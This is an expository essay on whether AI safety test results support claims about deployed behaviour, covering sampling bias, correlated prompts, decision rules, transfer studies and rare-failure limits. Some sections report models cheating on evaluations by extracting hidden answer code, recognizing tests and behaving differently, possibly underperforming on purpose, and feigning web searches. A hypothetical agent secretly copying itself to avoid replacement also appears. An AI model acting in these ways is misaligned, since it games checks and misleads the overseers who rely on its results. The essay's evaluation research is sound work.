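The 10,000 conversations estimate the pass rate about as accurately as 40 random ones would. If the model's true pass rate is 90%, the staff will find a pass rate of 94.7%. The usual formula would give that figure a margin of error of 0.4 points, but the actual error is 4.7 points.

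In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that staff were twice as likely to pick a conversation the model handled well as one it handled badly. The correlation is small despite this strong preference only because staff pick so few conversations of either kind.

The same correlation could even produce a sample with no failures. Meng shows that the pass rate limits how large the correlation can be, and for this sample a correlation of 0.005 is possible only if the model fails in at least 2.4% of all conversations. At exactly that rate, all 10,000 picked conversations are passes. Someone who treated them as a random sample would calculate an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, about one-eightieth of the true rate.

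Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between taking part and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those of a random sample of 400. Sampling the same share of a larger population gives more data and narrows the stated margin of error, but leaves the actual error unchanged.

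Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because it depends on the cases that staff didn't pick. Meng could estimate it only because he knew the election result. A developer could estimate it after each release by checking a random sample of conversations and comparing the result with the earlier test. Correlations from past releases would then suggest a plausible range for the next release, if staff kept picking cases in the same way.

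The identity also covers only selection errors. *Big data, big problems* (2021) responds to researchers who had used Meng's measure to criticize surveys about Covid vaccines. It argues that surveys have other sources of error and that the correlation can rise even when the way people are sampled stays the same. Even a random sample will give the wrong harm rate if the scoring is faulty.

### Related prompts and what counts as one trial

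Even a sample with no bias can contain less information than its size suggests. If a test consists of groups of *m* related prompts, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group, the usual estimate of the effective number of prompts is:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

For 520 prompts in groups of ten, even a correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the effective number. Kaur warns that this formula is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own harm rate and these rates vary around an average. The two methods give somewhat different bounds after a clean result:

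| Correlation within groups | Effective number of prompts | Bound from that number | Bound from a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

If a test finds no harmful answers, the developer cannot estimate the correlation from that test, because every answer had the same score. The developer must instead estimate it from another model or an earlier version that produced some harmful answers, and assume that the new model is similar.

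Sampling several answers to each prompt also creates groups of correlated answers. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, then 520 prompts can't provide more information than 1,040 independent answers, however often the developer repeats them. The testing budget is therefore usually better spent on new prompts than on repetitions.

The Claude 2 model card reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328, but the estimated rate of harm depends on whether each prompt or each response counts as a trial. If each prompt counts as one trial, Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. If each of the five responses to a prompt counts as one, and a single harmful response was enough to flag the prompt, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The card also reports that about half of the responses were affected in one flagged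 case, so harmful responses seem to have come in clusters.

A safety case should measure harm in the unit that matches its claim. The rate per response applies to a user who asks once, but the share of prompts that produced harm in any of five attempts is closer to the risk from someone who keeps trying until the model complies.

The choice between the two units does not determine which requests the 328 prompts represent. Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement described the harmful prompts in the company's internal red-team test as a "large representative set". A set can be representative only of a particular population, and to apply the result, readers need to know which population that is.

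### Drawing from real traffic

The most direct repair is to draw test prompts at random from requests that users have sent. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, illustrates how demanding random sampling can be with the example of randomly sampling spoken English sentences. Nobody has a list of all such sentences to sample from, but a company that keeps records of its users' requests has a list of past requests to its own product.

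In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that such a list is a better starting point than the usual assumption that data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every case is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. They deny that any such distribution exists for human behaviour, and hold that statisticians construct distributions afterwards from real people and their requests.

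Their alternative is to draw cases at random, without replacement, from a finite population. Suppose 286 of the 50,000 requests in the developer's pool would lead to a harmful answer. Fewer than 5% of the possible ways to draw 520 requests from the pool avoid all 286, which again gives a bound of 0.57%. The only randomness comes from the draw, so the developer needn't assume anything about how the requests came to exist or whether one user's requests influenced another's.

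Höltgen and Williamson prove a similar result for the harder problem of choosing a model after seeing the sample. If the sample is large enough, the error rate on it is close to the error rate on the remaining cases for all but a small share of possible draws. Even for the simplest class of models that offers any real choice, their formula requires nearly 6,000 cases to keep the two rates within ten percentage points of each other in 95% of draws.

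This replaces the assumption of independent, identically distributed data, but only for a population that the developer can name and draw from. The choice of population can change individual predictions. Höltgen and Williamson trained models on US census data to predict incomes, using either the latest year or the latest four years. About 10% of their tuned models' predictions differed by at least 10% between the two choices, although overall accuracy was nearly the same.

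A developer can't draw a sample today from any population that includes next month's requests. Deming described the same gap between last year's field and next year's. Höltgen and Williamson think their approach has the advantage of making people say which population they mean. They leave non-random samples to future work.

Random traffic also has practical drawbacks. If one conversation in a thousand contains a harmful request, 10,000 random conversations will include only about ten. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% for conversations in general but 26% for harmful requests. Old conversations also contain an old model's replies. A user's fifth message responds to what that model said, so replaying it to a new model may produce an exchange that no user would have had.

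### Reweighting, stratifying and modelling difficulty

If a test has the wrong proportions, a developer can correct them by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are more common in use than in the test. Suppose half of the conversations in use are long, but only 26 of the 520 test cases are. Each long case should then get ten times its original weight, and each short case about half. If all 520 results were clean, the weighted harm rate is still zero, but the upper bound rises from 0.57% to 5.4% because half of the estimate now depends on only 26 cases.

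A standard formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives this weighted sample an effective size of 99. But as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, Kish's measure reflects the extra noise from unequal weights, not any remaining selection bias. If the 26 long conversations are unusually polite, weighting them more heavily increases the influence of that politeness. Reweighting also can't help with cases of a kind absent from the test, because there is nothing to reweight.

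Stratifying fixes the proportions in advance. The developer divides the cases it can draw from into kinds, then draws at random within each. With 260 long and 260 short conversations, a test with no failures would again give a bound of 0.57%, without requiring more cases. A developer can also draw more than the natural share of a rare but dangerous kind and correct for this afterwards. To combine the results, the developer has to know how common each kind will be in deployment. It also has to draw at random within each kind, which is impossible if experts wrote the cases.

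Another approach uses the results of many models to estimate how difficult each prompt is. In a simple version, the log-odds of a harmful answer equal the prompt's difficulty minus the model's resistance to harm. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of a set of hard prompts, and ordinary requests are 2 units easier on this scale. The predicted harm rate on ordinary requests is then 0.7%.

This method lets a developer learn something from a test of deliberately hard prompts, but it requires more assumptions than the other repairs. It assumes that the prompts are hard for the new model in the same way as for older models, and that the developer knows how difficult real requests are. A model that is generally safe but has one unusual weakness violates the first assumption. If the new model never fails the test, the developer also has no failures to use in estimating its resistance precisely,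 so the prediction depends heavily on the assumed formula.

All these repairs make the linking assumption more specific and therefore easier to check. Someone who holds the middle view would count this as progress, because other people can test a claim about the share of long conversations. Someone who follows Neyman would say the developer is still taking a risk, though a smaller one.

### From a bound to a decision

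Suppose each use of the model brings 1 unit of benefit and each harmful answer does 50 units of harm. The average gain per use is 1 − 50 × the harm rate, so release is worthwhile if the harm rate is below 2%.

If the 520 prompts were a random sample of use, the developer can treat 0.57% as the highest plausible harm rate. Even at that rate, it would gain 0.71 per use, so it should release the model. But if 5% of use lies outside the test, the harm rate could be anywhere between 0 and 5.5%, and the developer could gain as much as 1 per use or lose as much as 1.77. It cannot tell from the 520 answers where in this range the harm rate lies, so it must decide under uncertainty whether to release the model.

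Machine learning researchers usually test a predictive algorithm on held-out data, which can't show how well it would perform on a different population. To address this problem explicitly, Dominitz and Manski propose that evaluators instead list all the populations that might have produced the data and all those on which the algorithm might be used, then calculate how well a decision rule would perform for each combination. This approach is statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1930s and 1940s.

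Someone still has to choose a criterion for comparing the results. Dominitz and Manski favour minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been, and the criterion picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest:

| Choice | Regret if the harm rate is 0 | Regret if the harm rate is 5.5% | Largest regret |
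|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Withhold | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The developer should therefore withhold the model. This table treats the 95% bound as a firm limit, but the conclusion holds without that assumption. Suppose the model never does harm on the cases the test covers and always does harm on the others. The test will always come out clean, so a rule of releasing after a clean result will always release this model and lose 1.5 per use. A rule of never releasing has a maximum regret of 1, and testing more prompts would not change the comparison.

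With these costs, the minimax-regret choice is to release if the bound is below 4%. The developer would meet this condition by showing that at most 3.4% of use lies outside the test. If it could reduce that share to 1.4%, the bound would fall below 2%, and release would be worthwhile across the whole range.

One objection is that the verdict depends on the possibility that the model does harm in every case the test missed, which few people would take seriously. Even with a harm rate of 0.57% on the cases the test covered, release has a positive expected value if the developer expects harm in fewer than 29% of the missing cases. Someone who thinks in terms of prior odds would probably release the model. Dominitz and Manski accept that averaging over one's beliefs can be appealing if those beliefs have a credible basis. The dispute is then about whether the developer has such a basis for its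 beliefs about untested cases.

Minimax regret is less cautious than Wald's minimax rule, which depends only on the worst outcome and so would withhold the model whenever a loss is possible. Savage criticized Wald's rule as "ultrapessimistic". Minimax regret also includes the benefit lost by withholding a good model, and it can favour a compromise. If the developer can release the model to a randomly chosen share of its users, the largest regret is smallest at a share of about 36%, where it falls from 1 to 0.64.

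The developer may do better to look for cases the test missed. Thirty clean answers to prompts drawn at random from the missing 5% would lower the bound from 5.5% to 0.55%, whereas thousands more prompts of the old kind would hardly change it. Drawing such a sample is easy if the missing cases are requests in Hindi, but impossible if nobody at the company has thought of them.

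## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to use

Researchers can partly check a linking assumption by comparing a model's test results with what happens when people use it. So far, agreement between the two has ranged from almost none to fairly good.

### Models alone and models with people

The example of failure comes from medicine. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The doctors agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that a sensible person should consider.

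The researchers first gave the full scenarios to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. Then 1,298 British adults worked through the scenarios as if they were the patients. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consult one of the models or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. People who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model did better at naming conditions and about as well at choosing a response.

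The transcripts show where information was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out symptoms the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds or more of all the conversations. But they suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which only a third were correct, and the ones people chose to report were correct hardly more often. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

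Neither of two common kinds of test would have predicted how people performed when using the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while people using the same model scored below 20% on the scenario. The researchers also replaced the people with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios that were hard for them differed from those that were hard for real people.

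The trial took place in 2024, and its participants read about symptoms they didn't have. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them will do better too. Results also depend on who the users are. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed difficult cases. Those with a language model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the evidence on practising clinicians in realistic settings limited and mixed. So a developer can't predict performance in use by subtracting the 60-point loss in Bean's trial from other test scores.

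A model could also be less dangerous in use than its test results suggest. Even if it can explain a dangerous procedure when an expert asks, a novice may fail to ask the right questions or pick out the right answer. A developer would have to test this with novices, as Bean and colleagues did with patients.

### How much of the gap a better test could close

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the trial to find out which differences between test and use caused the drop. They removed the test's simplifications one at a time:

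| Setting | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the query, with full information | 95% | |
| Patients write the query, in a single message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients and model have a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients give the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points to what they call task assumptions, which concern the conversation itself. A benchmark made from real patients' conversations could capture these. They attribute the other 30 points to outcome assumptions, which concern what people do with the answer. People make that decision outside the conversation, so no benchmark can capture it, and measuring it requires an experiment with people.

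These numbers come from a single study and may not apply elsewhere. The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps. In the table, people keep only about 53% of the model's correct suggestions (34 out of 64). If they would also have kept 53% had the model been right 95% of the time, counting their decisions first would attribute about 45 points to the decisions and only about 16 to the conversation. The even split is therefore a rough guide to where to look and doesn't measure two separate causes.

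Capturing the first 31 points would also be harder than it sounds, because the benchmark needs messages from real patients. Simulated patients are cheaper, but they were a poor substitute in Bean's trial.

A test can also measure the wrong outcome. Raman and colleagues describe another study, in which health workers preferred the notes they wrote with a language model's help and reconsidered which tests to order. But they were no better with the model at giving the right tests to the patients who needed them. Anyone who relied on the workers' opinions would have thought the system was a success.

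### The distance between test prompts and real requests

In Bean's trial, the test and real use involved the same medical problems, but safety tests often use prompts that hardly resemble ordinary requests. Kaur measured the difference by comparing AdvBench and a similar public collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of conversations between people and chatbots.

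Kaur used two measures of similarity, one based on the words in each prompt and the other on a neural network's representation of its meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real queries, so testing on both doesn't approximate ordinary use much better than testing on one.

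The difference between AdvBench and the 9,089 user queries would be a serious problem for a developer who claimed that a pass rate on AdvBench described typical conversations. But the queries came from ordinary users, few of whom were trying to do harm, so the difference doesn't show how well AdvBench represents attacks. A collection of harmful requests should differ from ordinary traffic, and it might still closely resemble what attackers send. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

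Even for ordinary users, a model may behave the same way when the wording differs. For example, it might refuse a request for a bomb recipe as reliably in a rambling conversation as in a terse test prompt. Measuring the distance between prompts can give a reason to check whether the behaviour carries over, but it can't replace that check.

### From answering questions to taking actions

The gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use may be wider when a developer tests a model by asking questions and then releases it as an agent, a system that can take actions such as running programs or sending email. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticize tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do.

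One example in the literature is a model that learns its developer is about to replace it. A questionnaire might contain three short paragraphs explaining the situation and a question about whether the model would secretly copy itself. A real agent would receive a jumble of lunch plans, office gossip, a fire safety policy and an email mentioning tomorrow's upgrade. Nobody would point out that the email mattered or that the agent could copy itself. The agent would also act over many steps, each of which could change what it saw next. A model's answer to the questionnaire predicts the agent's behaviour only if none of these differences affects what it does and the model can accurately report what it would do.

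Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Their argument shows that a developer needs evidence for the premise that behaviour in tests carries over to use, but it does not show that the premise is false. One way to avoid the problem is to test the whole agent in a realistic setting, which takes many more resources than asking it questions.

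### Lower and upper bounds on ability

For dangerous abilities, developers worry that a model will do better in use than in a test, rather than worse. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a computer during a test can break into that kind of computer, but if it fails, the testers may not have found a way to get it to succeed.

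In their main example, from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of programming error, in a set of cybersecurity tests called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problems, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Adding more problems to the original test would have made the 5% estimate more precise but would not have brought it closer to 71%.

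This is consistent with the developer's upper bound of 0.57%, calculated from 520 clean answers. The bound applies only to how often the model gives harmful answers to prompts from the pool when someone asks in the same way, not to what the model could do for a person who gave it better tools, trained it further or tried a new approach.

Barnett and Thiergart are again more hopeful about testing for misuse, because people can only misuse abilities they can bring out. If testers were better at this than any attacker, their failure to bring out an ability would be some evidence that attackers would fail too, but they would lose that advantage if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Such a failure is less reassuring about a model that acts on its own, because the model might learn the missing skill from information it comes across while working.

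As with a red-team campaign, how strongly a failed attempt suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how often the method succeeds with models that have it. The buffer-overflow case shows how badly testers can overestimate that rate. Anyone who assumed that the original setup was good at bringing out a model's skills would have been very confident in the wrong conclusion.

A later case shows that a score can depend just as much on what the testers count as success. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

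| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for judging whether the model will do the work as instructed. That method is less suited to setting an upper limit on the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Finding the hidden code may also take skills that would be dangerous elsewhere.

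METR nevertheless concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The confidential terms of the evaluation allowed OpenAI to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Models that recognize tests

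If an AI model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, its test results may not show how it behaves in use, however many tests are run. Similarly, drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so a researcher who measured speeds only at visible cameras could record a million cars without learning how fast people drive elsewhere.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

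Williams and colleagues also examined how often the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested when no one had asked about it. Explicit mentions appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests designed to reveal bad intentions, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Such reasoning also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in the tests than in replays of real conversations. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

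These figures don't show how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognizes a test. Recognition is harmless if behaviour stays the same, but if it changes, using more prompts or drawing them at random from the same pool won't correct for the difference, because the model may recognize every prompt as a test.

Tests of dangerous abilities could also understate what a model can do, because the model might deliberately do badly. Further training can sometimes reveal these abilities. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of success to train on, and humans can't supply those for abilities that go beyond their own.

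In September, OpenAI expanded the discussion of this kind of limitation in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card now warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should interpret any such absence alongside the findings on test recognition.

### Predictions checked against real traffic

The strongest evidence that test results can carry over also comes from Williams and colleagues. They took random conversations between users and an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model counted how often these replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025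 and March 2026.

They compared this method with OpenAI's usual test of disallowed content, which consists of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Here are five of the nine kinds of disallowed content, with the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1:

| Content | Failure rate on difficult prompts | Replayed conversations, failures per 100,000 replies | Real use, failures per 100,000 replies |
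|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| Hate | 11.7% → 15.9% | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.4 → 38.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4% → 16.3% | 27.9 → 21.3 | 31.0 → 23.6 |
| Sexual content | 5.4% → 6.6% | 58.4 → 65.0 | 69.4 → 53.0 |

The difficult prompts greatly overstate how often the models fail. For hate, GPT-5.1's failure rate was about 400 times as high on them as in real use. This isn't a flaw in itself, and OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 documentation that such error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". But the difficult prompts were also poor at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 7 times (54%), compared with 12 times (92%) for the replayed conversations.

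Three of the six misses with the difficult prompts concerned extremism. All four models had a clean result on that part of the test, while the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. The real rates were always low, but the clean results did not show that the rates were changing.

The replayed conversations also predicted how common each problem would be, usually to within a factor of two to five. Across 60 predictions, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which.

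A harder test is whether the method does better than a simple forecast that nothing will change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations did better than this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and were no better on average. They did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer doesn't know in advance which those will be. The method's advantage over the difficult prompts in estimating rates was also slight. It just reached the usual level of statistical significance, after the researchers corrected errors they found once they had seen the outcomes.

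The worst prediction concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of this error to differences between the software they used to replay conversations and the software real users had. The old model's replies in the conversations contributed less to the error. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

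The work calls for caution, partly because OpenAI's own staff did it and used OpenAI models to judge the replies. The same judge scored both the replays and the real conversations, so any misbehaviour it consistently missed would be missing from both, and the two would still agree. The researchers left out business customers and programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, as well as conversations with attached files. They revised their predictions for GPT-5.4 after its release, though before looking at the outcomes, and made the predictions for earlier models only in retrospect.

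The record also covers only three releases, all from one series of models. By Spelda and Stritecky's reasoning, the sample size is therefore three, however many conversations each comparison included. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Still, a linking assumption needs this kind of support. Someone who holds that a pass rate is evidence once its assumptions have support can cite a record of predictions, with known errors, for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The method also reduces the problem of test recognition. With this method, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, far closer than in conventional tests.

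Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to imitate tool responses, working from about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. At first, another model mistook the imitation for the real record only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The replays are therefore realistic, but only a comparison with later use can show whether the predicted rates are right.

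### Public data and stable rankings

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five newer OpenAI models. Although the conversations were two to three years old, 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues put the average error of predictions from WildChat at a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations.

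For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tool use, Sheahan and Carroll found prediction errors about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it has few situations in which such misbehaviour could occur. This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument that behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to behaviour as an agent.

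Rankings of models seem to carry over better than rates. Sheahan and Carroll used a model to judge how 15 models from four companies answered 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared the ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Among the 11 models that appeared in both, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs, even though one used everyday chats and the other used invented high-stakes situations.

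Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious misbehaviour. They don't know which is right. The judge was an OpenAI model and could have favoured other OpenAI models, although replacing it with a different OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking.

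Stable rankings can also be misleading. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on "accuracy on the line", the common finding that models which do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. The pattern can fail when a model has learned a shortcut. One model learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the presence of chest tubes, which doctors insert only after diagnosis. A model that relied more on the tubes could score higher on such X-rays but miss more undiagnosed patients.

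Salaudeen and Koyejo found that many standard collections for testing how well models generalize contain no shortcuts that would hurt performance if they stopped working. Model rankings on these collections stay stable for that reason, so they can't show which models would cope if a shortcut failed. The exam-like format of many safety prompts could also be a shortcut. If a model refuses harmful requests partly because they look like test prompts, training it on more such prompts could raise its pass rate without making it more likely to refuse harmful requests from real users.

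## Whether tests can support claims about rare and catastrophic failures

Suppose the developer has solved the problems of sampling and transfer, so its test prompts are a random sample of real use and the model behaves the same way in tests as with users. The upper bound from a clean result then applies to real use, but it may still be far too high. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in ten million uses, the developer would need about 30 million clean answers, but it has only 520. Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did.

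### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation limits catastrophic failures of a critical system to one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they didn't find the limit excessive. The limit formally excluded software faults, but they argued against exempting software from such requirements.

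A tester who sees no failures in *t* hours can put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*t*, by the rule of three. For a bound of one in a billion:

*t* = 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours ≈ 340,000 years

Testing several copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With ten copies, which they thought was usually the most that testers could afford, the first failure would take about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years.

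AI developers have one advantage, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and get each answer in seconds. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. This didn't help with aircraft, whose computers already handle ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. An AI developer would have to judge all 30 million answers, and overlooking the one harmful answer would make a failed test look like a pass.

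Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report that, in tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

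A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the software can give confidence in the repair. A developer that retrains its model after each harmful answer has the same problem.

Mechanical engineers can often reason from one load to another, as when they infer that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this doesn't work for software, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. Language models seem to be similar, and Kaur cites published attacks that get past a model's refusals just by putting a request into the past tense.

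Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to demonstrate such high reliability for complex software. According to *Design for Validation*, the British Civil Aviation Authority still certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software for flight, even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify that software. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that its writers also recognize how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

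The alternative is to claim less. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and that a separate hardwired system had a target of one in 10,000. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Engineers can demonstrate a rate of at most one in 1,000 with 99% confidence by running about 4,600 tests without a failure.

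### The rates at which AI tests stop being informative

Kaur calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would produce a clean result by luck:

| Harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
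| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The developer would need about 3,000 prompts to give a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts less than a 5% chance of passing. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. A harm rate of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 prompts.

Kaur also calculated the harm rate below which no affordable test is informative. Let *N* be the largest number of prompts that testers can afford, *r* the acceptable harm rate as a fraction of the unsafe one, and τ the likelihood ratio they want to reach. The boundary is approximately:

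−ln τ / (*N* × (1 − *r*))

Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 test prompts, sets the acceptable rate of harm at half the unsafe rate, and requires only that a clean result halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Under these assumptions, if unsafe models do harm less often than about once in 72,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean answers won't halve the odds. Kaur thinks testers should in that case stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well enough.

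The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption, and OpenAI's study of 1.3 million conversations suggests that some developers can already exceed it. A limit of one million prompts for a single model would move the boundary to about one in 720,000. But if users have 100 million conversations with the model, a harm at that rate would still occur about 140 times, which is much too often for a catastrophe.

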